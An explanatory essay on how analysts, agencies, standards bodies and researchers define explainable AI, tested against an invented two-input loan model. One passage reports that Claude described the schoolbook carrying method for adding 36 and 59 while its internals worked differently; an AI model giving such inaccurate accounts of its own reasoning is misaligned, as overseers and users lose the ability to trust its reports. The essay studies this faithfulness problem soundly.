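# What counts as explainable AI: definitions, components and tests

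## What is being explained, and a loan model to explain

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. According to *Explainable AI*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, the field took its present shape after 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on models that people could understand and that still predicted well. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) quotes the researchers who coined the term, who hoped for a system that could show its user "an easily understood chain of reasoning". People now define "explainable" in several ways that overlap but don't agree, though all the definitions use a few basic terms.

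### Models, training and black boxes

A model is a procedure that turns an input into an output. When a bank decides on a loan, the input is what the bank knows about the applicant. The output is the decision to approve or deny the loan, an example used in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers often write *f* for the model, *x* for one input and *f(x)* for the output.

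Programmers can write such a procedure by hand, rule by rule, but most developers of modern AI use training instead. They start with a procedure full of adjustable numbers and run it on many examples, while an algorithm changes the numbers when the outputs are wrong. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, these numbers are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that each weight sets the strength of one connection between two small processing units. No person chooses the weights individually, and after training they hold whatever regularities helped with the examples.

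The same assessment separates a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. (Anyone checking a claim of explainability should ask which of the two it covers. A perfect account of the model will miss a filter that someone bolted on afterwards.)

A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives two possible reasons: the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it is proprietary. If a company keeps a ten-line scorecard secret, publishing it would let people follow it at once. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would help very little, because there may be billions of parameters and, as IEEE rightly says, no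 readable correspondence links a single one to a concept.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces this problem to the goal of training. Standard training optimises for prediction, and nothing in it creates variables that a person could read and that also drive the output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that Claude's learned strategies "arrive inscrutable to us".

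Researchers disagree about how opaque neural networks still are. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons (the small processing units), even in models with trillions of parameters. Two months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, reported a shift away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two positions are partly compatible, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still be far from able to trace one loan application through all of them to a decision.

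### A loan model small enough to check

Banks have a commercial reason to accept black boxes. In a mid-2026 survey of 300 banking executives by the research firm FT Longitude, sponsored by SAS and Microsoft, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. Suppose one of these banks buys a black box along with software that explains its decisions. The bank would have to compare the explanations with what the model really does to find out whether they are correct, but it cannot see what the model does.

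A toy model avoids this problem. The model below and its applicants are invented. The model is small enough to check by hand, so anyone can compare an explanation of it with how it actually works.

The model has two yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady income, and whether the applicant has a long credit history. Every applicant starts with 50 points. A steady income adds 20 and a long history adds 10. An applicant with both gets a further 20. Approval needs 80 points. Writing *I* = 1 for a steady income, *H* = 1 for a long history, and 0 otherwise:

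score = 50 + 20*I* + 10*H* + 20*IH*

Two hundred people apply.

| Applicant has | Score | Decision | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | Declined | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Steady income only | 70 | Declined | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Long history only | 60 | Declined | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Both | 100 | Approved | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| All | | | 200 | 120 | 80 |

No real lender has the "would repay" column, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The lender here approves 80 people, of whom 72 repay, and declines 120, of whom 48 would have repaid. Its decision is right for 144 of the 200 applicants, or 72%.

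Two properties make this small model harder to explain than its size suggests. First, it gives a bonus to applicants who have both a long credit history and a steady income. A long history is therefore worth 30 points to an applicant with a steady income but 10 points to one without, so there is no single answer to how much credit history counts. Second, the two inputs usually match, with 160 of the 200 applicants having both or neither. Someone who sees only the decisions will find it hard to tell which input is responsible.

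The score, by the way, is a number of points and not a probability. Applicants with 50 points repay 30% of the time.

### Four things to ask about

According to *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), an explanation has an explainer, a person who receives it (the explainee) and a matter that it explains (the *explanandum*). The explanandum deserves the most care. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) says that confusion in the field very often arises because nobody has said what the explanandum is. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) lists an event inside a system, a decision, behaviour under certain circumstances, and even how to reach a goal by using the system as possible explananda.

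Most of what people want to know about a model falls into four categories. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. They use "reasoning" to mean how the model came to a particular decision, "functioning" to mean its internal workings, and "behaviour" to mean how it operates overall, which an observer can study from inputs and outputs alone. Phillips and colleagues add the process behind a system, meaning its design and workflow, along with documentation and information about the data used to develop it.

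The toy model shows how differently the four answers read.

- **One output.** Why did the lender turn down an applicant with a steady income and a short credit history? The application scored 70 and needed 80. A long history would have brought it to 100.
- **General behaviour.** The lender approves applicants who have both a steady income and a long history, and nobody else. An outsider could discover this by submitting the four possible applications, without ever seeing a point score.
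- **Internal mechanism.** This is the formula, with its 50 starting points and its bonus.
- **The process of building and testing.** For a real lender, this would cover which past loans the developers trained on, who chose the cut-off of 80, and what tests the model passed. For the toy, the honest answer is that somebody picked round numbers and tested nothing.

A good answer to one of these may not answer another. A bank might publish a thorough account of its data and tests and still be unable to tell a particular applicant why it refused the loan. Different mechanisms can also produce the same decisions. Suppose a rival model starts everyone at 50 and adds 25 points for each input, with no bonus. It scores applicants at 50, 75 or 100 and, with the same cut-off, makes the same decision as the lender's model in all 200 cases. Someone who described the lender's model that way would predict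 every decision correctly but be wrong about how it works.

People also confuse the model with the world. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* distinguishes explaining a prediction from explaining the thing predicted. The toy model gives more points for a steady income than for a long credit history, but applicants with only a steady income and those with only a long history repay at the same rate, 12 in 20. A loan officer who concluded from the points that income is the better sign of a reliable borrower would be wrong about borrowers, even though the explanation of the model was correct.

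### Inherently interpretable or post-hoc

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. The toy model is one, because anyone can work out any of its decisions with the formula alone. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after training, as when a bank runs a second program to report which inputs mattered to a large neural network. Phillips and colleagues note that many post-hoc methods don't need access to the model's internals if they can query it for outputs on chosen inputs.

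Rudin argues against relying on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

Suppose we explain the toy model post hoc with the rule "the lender approves anyone with a steady income". This rule agrees with the model on 180 of the 200 applicants (90%). The 20 it gets wrong are the people with a steady income whom the lender declined, and they are among the most likely to ask for an explanation. The rule "the lender approves anyone with a long credit history" also scores 90%, so a high rate of agreement does not determine which input an explanation should cite.

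Simple models might predict less well, so it does not follow that everyone should use them. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) assume in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that performance and transparency trade off against each other. Rudin calls it a myth that they must. Her best-known case is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. Her claim is strongest for data that come in meaningful columns, as loan applications do. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

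A model type that sounds simple isn't necessarily explainable, either. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that a large regression (a weighted sum like the loan score, with far more terms) may not be explainable even when a neural network with few connections is. They also distinguish an *explainable* model, which allows for explanation, from an *explained* one, for which somebody has produced and verified an explanation. Buyers tend to assume that the explainable models vendors offer have already been explained.

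### Local or global

A local explanation accounts for one output: "this application scored 70 and needed 80." A global explanation accounts for the whole model: "only applicants with both a steady income and a long history get loans." Nauta and colleagues write the local kind as *e(f(x))* and the global kind as *e(f)*, where *e* is the explanation method.

In the toy model, every local explanation can be derived from the global one. This is rarely possible with large models, and most methods in the research that Nauta and colleagues reviewed explain single predictions. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), work on language also favours local explanations because single predictions are easier to inspect and validate. A bank could therefore have many local explanations without knowing its overall lending policy.

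### Faithful or plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects what the model did, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for language models, treats these as separate measures. If the lender wrote to an applicant who has only a steady income, "Your income is too low for a loan of this size," most people would believe it. But the model has no input for income or loan size, so the letter would be plausible but unfaithful.

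Anthropic found a similar case in a real model. When its researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Claude's description was a good account of how a person adds, so nobody could have known it was false of Claude without looking inside the model.

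Whether an explanation is faithful is also separate from whether the decision was right. The lender declines 20 applicants who have only a steady income, and 12 of them would have repaid. "You scored 70 and needed 80" is a faithful explanation for all 20, including the 12 bad decisions. Nauta and colleagues are more concerned about explanations that look absurd, because the fault may lie in the model's reasoning or in the method that produced the explanation, and a person cannot tell which just by looking. They reviewed papers that introduced explanation methods at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that seemed reasonable, which can show only that the explanations are plausible.

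Someone who meets the claim "this system is explainable" therefore has to find out whose definition the speaker is using, and whether it concerns single outputs, general behaviour, the mechanism, or the process of building and testing. They then have to split that definition into its parts and check the system against each one.

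## Definitions used by analysts, public agencies and standards bodies

A company shopping for explainable AI is likely to come across Gartner's definition early. Gartner is a research firm that sells technology advice to businesses, and vendors of explainability software quote its definition in their publicity. The US government and the international standards organisations have their own definitions. All of these definitions share some parts, but they differ most on whether a system must explain individual decisions and whether its explanations must be true.

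### Four capabilities and five aims

In a press release of 30 March, Gartner (2026) gives its current definition, a single sentence that credits explainable AI with four capabilities. It "describes a model", shows where the model is strong and where it is weak, predicts how the model will probably behave, and picks out "potential biases". Gartner adds that explainable AI can clarify how a model functions "to a specific audience", with the aim of accuracy, fairness, accountability, stability and transparency in automated decisions.

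"Describes a model" is the loosest of these phrases. Gartner sets no minimum depth for the description, so the toy loan model's whole formula would qualify, and so would one line on a product page listing its two yes/no inputs, points total and cut-off of 80.

Strengths and weaknesses are facts about performance. The loan model's strength is that 72 of the 80 people it approves repay, and its weakness is that it rejects 48 people who would have repaid. Nobody can calculate these numbers from the formula alone, so finding them requires ordinary testing, which compares the model's decisions with what borrowers went on to do.

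The phrase about likely behaviour is ambiguous because either software or a person who has read the explanation could make the prediction. The difference hardly matters for the loan model, since one sentence ("It approves people with both a steady income and a long credit history") lets anyone predict every decision. It matters a great deal for a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, because people can type almost anything into it and no one can list what it will do with each input.

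The loan formula has no input for age, but the lender may well be declining young applicants more often because they have had less time to build up a credit history. A reader of the formula can suspect this bias, which is sufficient because Gartner asks only for "potential" biases. The lender would need to know the applicants' ages to confirm it.

The specific audience appears only in the second sentence, as something XAI "can" serve. A description that no one outside the data science team could follow would still meet the literal wording of the first sentence.

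Gartner's five aims are an odd mixture. Accuracy is a property of the decisions, and even a perfect explanation of the loan model would leave it right 72% of the time until someone used the explanation to improve it. Accountability applies to the people who answer for the decisions. Gartner doesn't define stability, which could mean steady performance from month to month or similar answers for similar applicants. Phillips and colleagues at NIST instead list accuracy, fairness, accountability and transparency beside explainability as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. This seems better, because a model can be both unfair and perfectly explainable, and the explanation may be how people discover the unfairness.

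### An older definition applied to chatbots

The public record of how Gartner's wording developed is incomplete. In February 2019, Gartner (2019) named explainable AI as one of ten trends in data and analytics. Instead of a formal definition, it gave the example of software platforms that automatically write natural-language explanations of a model's accuracy, attributes, statistics and features. The example does not cover future behaviour or bias.

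The four-part sentence was in place by August 2021. Fiddler, which sells model-monitoring software, quoted it that year from a Gartner report on data science and machine learning. SUPERWISE, a competitor, quoted both sentences from reports of July 2025, and they match the 2026 release. The list of four capabilities is therefore older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and Gartner now applies it unchanged to LLMs.

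Gartner's definition of explainable AI (XAI) in its 2026 release mentions only the model, so it doesn't fit explanations of single outputs very well. Yet in the same release, Gartner analyst Pankaj Prasad says that XAI shows "why a model responded a certain way", which concerns a single response. Gartner also advises companies to trace the reasoning steps and source data behind each output of high-impact systems. A buyer who turned the definition into a checklist would therefore leave out the explanation of individual responses, which Prasad treats as the purpose of XAI.

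Gartner's headline forecast in the release is that by 2028 the growing importance of XAI will bring investment in LLM observability to 50% of generative AI deployments, up from 15% at the time of the release. Observability tools monitor a model in use, tracking things like response times, cost, bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The percentages seem to count deployments that have such tools, not the share of generative AI spending that goes to observability. Gartner presents the growing importance of explainability as the cause of the increase in monitoring, but doesn't forecast how many deployments will be explainable under any definition. Gartner also doesn't explain in the release how it arrived at either percentage.

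According to Gartner, XAI shows why a model gave a response, while observability checks how the response came about and whether anyone can rely on it. The distinction is blurry in practice because bias falls under both. Buyers may also find the distinction unclear in the market. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) called AI observability one of the year's most consequential developments but described the market as immature and fragmented, with many providers covering a single layer of the technology.

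Both vendors quoted the definition while announcing that Gartner had named them as a "sample vendor" for explainable AI. This isn't a certificate. Both announcements carry Gartner's disclaimer that it does not endorse any vendor or product in its research. Fiddler's announcement also shows how easily a definition and a product can come apart. After quoting the four capabilities, Fiddler describes software that works out how much each input contributed to an outcome. Researchers call this feature attribution, and it is a perfectly respectable kind of explanation, but it isn't one of the four. (Fiddler also offers monitoring that it says helps teams avoid bias, which is.)

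### What became of the single decision

DARPA drew up a similar list ten years before Gartner's release, in its August 2016 call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The call describes an end user who depends on an AI system's decisions or recommendations "and therefore needs to understand the rationale" for them, such as an intelligence analyst who has to know why an algorithm has picked out some activity for further investigation. The programme was to give such users an explanation of individual decisions, an understanding of the system's overall strengths and weaknesses, a sense of how it will behave in future, and "perhaps" an understanding of how to correct its mistakes.

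Two of DARPA's items, strengths and weaknesses and future behaviour, reappear in Gartner's definition. The overlap may be a coincidence, because Gartner's release cites no source for its wording and two groups asking what users need could easily arrive at the same items. The differences are more useful to a buyer. DARPA wanted a rationale for each decision, whereas Gartner uses the phrase "describes a model". Gartner also adds bias and omits the correction of mistakes.

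DARPA's interest in individual decisions came partly from the history of the field. According to its call, early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols a person could more or less read, so they could produce a trace of their steps that served as the basis for an explanation. Those systems proved expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning worked much better, but its models formed their own internal representations and left no such trace.

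The call divided the work into three problems: how to build more explainable models, how to design the interface that presents an explanation, and how psychology can help identify what makes an explanation effective. Teams were to test their ideas on two kinds of task, classifying events in multimedia data and choosing actions for a simulated autonomous system. DARPA planned four years of work from May 2017. Eleven development teams took part, and their studies involved about 12,700 participants. DARPA's 2021 retrospective concluded that there was no universal solution, which is unsurprising given the range of things on the original list.

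Other companies' definitions do cover individual outputs. IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026) defines XAI as processes and methods that let people "comprehend and trust the results and output" of machine learning algorithms. It adds, in a list much like Gartner's, that XAI describes a model, its expected impact and its potential biases.

KuppingerCole, another analyst firm, offers three questions for deciding whether a model is interpretable. Does the user clearly understand why the model gave an individual result? Is the user left wondering why it didn't give a different one? Can the user tell whether the model relies on information that a person would consider correct? For the loan applicant with a steady income and a short credit history, "you scored 70 and needed 80" answers the first question. To answer the second, the applicant also needs to know that a long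 history would have raised the score to 100. The third depends on what people think a lender should consider, which more detail about the points can't determine.

IBM's phrase "comprehend and trust" is a problem because understanding a model sometimes destroys trust in it. KuppingerCole mentions a model that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves and did so by detecting snow in the picture. That explanation was good, and it gave people a strong reason to stop using the model. Taken strictly, IBM's wording would count it as a failure, because it allowed people to comprehend the output but not to trust it. DARPA avoided the problem by adding the word "appropriately". It called for techniques that help users "appropriately trust" AI systems, which leaves room for not trusting them at all.

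### Whether the explanation has to be true

None of the definitions so far requires an explanation to be correct. DARPA's call even suggests, as one research direction, using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such an explanation could be true, but the method offers no particular assurance that it is.

NIST makes correctness a requirement. Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for systems that are intended or required to be explainable (they accept that some AI systems may not need explanations at all):

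- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the people who are supposed to receive the explanation can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

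The first principle comes before the others because an explanation must exist before anyone can judge its quality. The principle sets no standard of quality, so even a false or incomprehensible explanation satisfies it.

Suppose the lender sends one of these three letters to the applicant with only a steady income.

1. "*I* = 1, *H* = 0, score = 70 < 80."
2. "Your income is too low for a loan of this size."
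3. "You have a steady income but a short credit history. We approve only applicants who have both a steady income and a long history."

All three are explanations in NIST's sense. The first is accurate, but most applicants wouldn't understand it. The second is the plausible but unfaithful letter from the last section. Only the third satisfies both the meaningful and the accuracy principles. It doesn't mention points, but the principles allow omissions. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a finding in full technical detail to a colleague and much more simply to an undergraduate. They acknowledge that the two principles can conflict, since a detailed account may be accurate but useless to its audience, and a short one may be clear but incomplete. They don't specify when simplification becomes falsehood, so anyone who applies the principles will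 have to decide.

The fourth principle fits oddly with the others because NIST presents it as a property of explanations but defines it in terms of when a system should give an answer. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should recognise that it is outside the classifier's domain. A system can also break the principle by answering a suitable question with too little confidence. The loan model can't meet this requirement because it has only two possible answers. If the applicant's credit records are missing and a clerk enters 0, the model will score the applicant as someone with a short history. The letter that follows will accurately explain the decision, even though the model should not have made one.

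NIST wants the system itself to detect when a weakness affects the case it is handling, which goes further than Gartner's "strengths and weaknesses". Under Gartner's wording, a vendor can list weaknesses once, in a document, and leave the user to notice when one applies.

NIST is less strict about what an explanation must cover. Its first principle allows evidence for outputs "and/or" processes, so a complete file on how a bank built its model would count as an explanation. Phillips and colleagues call their definition "deliberately broad", to suit many kinds of system. A vendor's claim to follow the four principles is therefore incomplete until the vendor states whether its explanations cover outputs, processes or both.

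The newest official definition is in a technical specification from ISO and IEC, the two organisations that publish most international technical standards. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254, 2025) notes that the field uses "explainability", "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency" inconsistently, and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets "a given human audience" comprehend "the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that methods may also work by enabling people to reach their own interpretation. Under this definition, the loan model would still be explainable to an audience that could work through its formula, even if the lender only published the formula and never wrote to anyone.

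The March 2025 draft of the specification defines two kinds of reason. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A *justification* is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what affected the system. An explanation is either of these, expressed in a way humans can understand.

For an applicant whom the lender approved, "You scored 100 and needed 80" is a rationale. "Nine in ten people with a steady income and a long credit history repay their loans" is a justification. It is true and would persuade most loan officers, but the model does not use repayment rates. A system that offered only justifications could count as explainable under the draft's definitions, but under NIST's, a justification that people took for the model's own reason would fail the test of explanation accuracy. A buyer who reads "explainable in accordance with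 ISO/IEC" should therefore ask whether the system gives rationales or only justifications.

The draft defines a measure called behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's decisions. This measure is weaker than it sounds, because the rival formula from the last section would have perfect behavioural accuracy as an explanation of the lender's model and still get the mechanism wrong.

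(The draft also gives separate names to the two sorts of black box that Rudin distinguishes: a *closed box* is one that outsiders can't see into, and an *opaque box* is one they couldn't follow if they did.)

### The definitions side by side

The table shows which parts of an explainable system each of the five main definitions covers. "Partly" means that a definition includes a related idea but not the full part. The ISO/IEC column uses the 2025 draft's meaning of "behaviour", which covers single decisions, relationships among many decisions, and future decisions.

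| Part | Gartner | DARPA | Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | ISO/IEC | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for single outputs | No | Yes | Yes, or for the process | Yes | Yes |
| Describes the model or system as a whole | Yes | Partly: overall strengths and weaknesses | Yes, or single outputs | Yes | Yes |
| States strengths and weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Partly: knowledge limits | No | Partly: accuracy |
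| Conveys future behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: the reasons for it | Partly: expected impact |
| Identifies bias | Yes | No | No: a separate characteristic | No: a possible benefit | Yes |
| Suits a particular audience | Optional | Yes: end users | Yes | Yes | Yes: human users |
| Explanation must be correct | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| System holds back outside its limits | No | No | Yes | No | No |
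| Helps users correct mistakes | No | "Perhaps" | No | No: a possible benefit | No |

A "no" means only that the part is missing from the definition. ISO/IEC, for instance, expects explanations to help developers find and fix bugs and help users uncover unwanted bias, but its definition of explainability doesn't require either.

Only one organisation in the table explicitly requires explanations to be correct. The others may have assumed it, but a definition that leaves the requirement unstated gives a buyer little basis for objecting when an explanation turns out to be wrong. This matters because false explanations are common and hard to spot.

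### Whether a test report is an explanation

One objection to the broad definitions is that they make the word "explainable" meaningless. If stating a model's strengths, weaknesses, likely behaviour and potential biases makes it explainable, then any thorough evaluation is an explanation.

The loan model supports the objection. If the lender sealed the model so that nobody could see the formula, a tester could still write this report: "The model takes two yes/no inputs. It is right for 144 of 200 applicants, and 90% of those it approves repay, but it turns away 48 people who would have repaid. It will approve applicants with both a steady income and a long credit history and decline the rest. It may disadvantage young people." The report covers all four of Gartner's capabilities, yet the tester never found out how the model works. Every word of it would also be true of the rival formula.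 A model can therefore meet Gartner's definition and still be a complete black box.

The usual reply, which is also true, is that people need these facts to rely on a system properly. For example, a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model can use the test result that 12 of the 20 applicants with only a steady income would have repaid, but gets no help from "This applicant scored 70 and needed 80." DARPA wanted users to understand a system's strengths and weaknesses for much the same reason, and ISO/IEC lists deciding how much to rely on a system among the things users want from explainability. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also takes a broad view, including fairness and "safety and performance" among its six types of explanation.

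But the reply shows only that users need the facts, not that the facts explain anything. Drivers need to know a car's stopping distance, for example, but it doesn't tell them how the brakes work.

ISO/IEC's specification suggests a better place to draw the line. It sorts the technical approaches to explainability into four families:

- *Empirical analysis* studies a model through tests. It includes error analysis, evaluation broken down into fine detail, and ablation, which means removing something and seeing what changes.
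- *Post hoc methods* produce local or global explanations of a model that already exists.
- *Inherently interpretable components* are parts that people can understand directly.
- *Architecture- and task-driven methods* build explainability into the design of the system, for example by splitting a task into several steps or by having the system generate a rationale alongside its answer.

(Methods for explaining the data have a separate heading.) The first family amounts to official recognition that some testing counts as explanation. Under the definition of explainability, a test counts only if its result helps somebody understand the reasons for the system's behaviour.

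By that standard, the 72% figure alone is not an explanation. A breakdown of the errors comes closer. The loan model is wrong about 10% of applicants who have both a steady income and a long history, 30% of those who have neither, and 60% of those who have exactly one. This suggests that the model gives too little weight to a single favorable factor, which is a clue to how it works but not a full account.

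Ablation reveals more. If the tester enters 0 for everyone's credit history, the highest possible score is 70 and the model approves nobody. If the tester enters 0 for income instead, the highest possible score is 60 and the model again approves nobody. This shows that approval depends on both inputs, and that the two one-input rules from the last section each leave out half the reason. The tester can learn this without looking inside the model, but would still need to see the points to tell the lender's formula from the rival one.

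ISO/IEC and Gartner treat fairness testing differently. ISO/IEC acknowledges that fairness frameworks and data analytics tools can contribute to understanding a system, but it classes them as complementary methods and leaves them out of the specification. This exclusion limits the scope of one document and doesn't prove that a bias audit can never explain anything. Still, a vendor whose only evidence is a bias audit could claim one of Gartner's four capabilities, while the audit would not fit any of ISO/IEC's four families.

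The objection is a good reason to reject Gartner's sentence as a definition of explanation, but it barely affects the sentence's use as a list of what a buyer should receive. A company that wants to keep Gartner's wording in a contract could add that the system must explain individual outputs and that the vendor must show those explanations are correct.

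## Definitions used by researchers

Researchers have offered many definitions of explainable AI, and they conflict. According to *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), some authors still distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" while others use the words interchangeably, and the choice often reflects a discipline's intuitions more than any shared theory. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 people from industry and academia considered the two words interchangeable.

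Most papers don't formally define what they are after. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer yes/no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanations were supposed to achieve. (The figure is approximate. When the researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88% of them.)

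Two vendors can therefore cite respectable research for the sentence "our model is explainable" and mean quite different things by it.

### How a model works, and what else people can learn from it

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. He concluded that the word covers several separate ideas, which he sorted into two groups. Transparency means understanding how the model works. Post-hoc interpretability means getting useful information from a trained model, possibly without learning how it works.

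He then divided transparency into three:

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the loan model with a pencil.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "20 points for a steady income". A short formula fails if its inputs are anonymous codes.
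- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models (weighted sums), mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with new data. Nobody can promise that for deep neural networks. The loan model had no training, so the question doesn't arise.

(Other researchers use "simulatability" for how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation, which a person might manage without being able to do any of the sums.)

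A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A weighted sum with thousands of terms has algorithmic transparency, but it is too large for anyone to keep in mind at once. Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a model. Decomposability can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. The loan formula has a mild form of this problem, because "10 points for a long history" describes one term correctly but leaves out the bonus.

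Post-hoc interpretations include written reasons, pictures of what a network has learned, and similar past cases. Lipton points out that if humans are interpretable at all, they are interpretable in this way, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. He also warns that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason was discrimination, and developers who tune explanations to satisfy people could reproduce this problem at scale.

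In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Zachary Lipton argues that anyone who claims interpretability should specify a definition. They can then demonstrate transparency directly, but for a post-hoc explanation they must state an objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

### Making the audience part of the definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if it can explain or present things "in understandable terms to a human". This definition, adapted from a dictionary, leaves much open, and their account of when people need explanations is more useful. People don't need explanations from a machine that sorts mail by postal code, because they have tested such machines thoroughly and trust them. They need explanations when the problem's formal specification leaves out something they care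 about, which the paper calls incompleteness. A lender, for example, may want to be fair but have a notion of fairness too abstract to turn into a formula. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can often measure and reason about without any explanation.

They also propose three grades of evaluation, which would work as follows for the loan model.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and real tasks. Loan officers would decide applications with and without the explanation, and researchers would compare their mistakes. Ideally a third group would get explanations written by a person, as a baseline.
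- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Volunteers would see an explanation and an applicant, then predict the model's decision. Or they would see the decision too, and say what would have to change to reverse it.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. Researchers would count the terms in the formula, say, and treat a low count as a sign of interpretability. This means little unless someone has already shown with human subjects that shorter formulas are easier to understand.

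Cheaper evaluations provide weaker evidence, and researchers mostly avoid the expensive ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in only 11% of the papers they surveyed.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable AI as one that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make the way it works "clear or easy to understand". By this definition, the loan formula might make the model explainable to a data scientist but not to most applicants. The sentence people quote doesn't require accuracy, so a clear but false explanation could satisfy it. They probably intended to require accuracy, since elsewhere in the same paper they describe an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision maker.

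Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect from an explanation. His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and the right answer depends on the alternative they have in mind (the *foil*). Suppose a single calculation gives an applicant with a steady income and a short credit history a score of 70, and the lender declines the application. If the applicant asks "Why did you decline me instead of approving me?", the answer is the short credit history. If the applicant asks "Why did I score 70 instead of 50?", the answer is the steady income.

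Miller also found that explanations are selective, since people expect one or two causes rather than all of them, and social, since a good explainer considers what the other person already believes. Statistics alone tend to leave people unsatisfied. He therefore distinguishes explanation from causal attribution (working out the causes). If the lender sends an applicant its formula, it has disclosed every cause of the decision but, in Miller's view, may still not have explained it. Yet the formula is about as transparent as a model can be in Lipton's sense. A vendor who cites Lipton and a customer who has read Miller could therefore disagree about whether the vendor's model is explainable.

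### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that need no separate explanation. Such models usually have a constrained form, such as very few terms or a score that can only rise as income rises. She thinks no all-purpose definition is possible, because the helpful constraint varies by field.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, but in the lender example, the rule "approve applicants who have both a steady income and a long history, and decline the rest" matches the point formula on all 200 applicants. Rudin would reply that the lender no longer needs the formula, and she would be right, since the rule alone would give the same decisions.

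Rudin argues that a model can reproduce a black box's decisions without explaining them. Suppose a black box predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black". That rule would be false about the black box, which never uses race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded that COMPAS depends on race. She would like researchers to stop calling such approximations explanations and call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

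Some of Rudin's objections are more practical. If clerks mistype 1% of COMPAS's 130 or more factors, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent). She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

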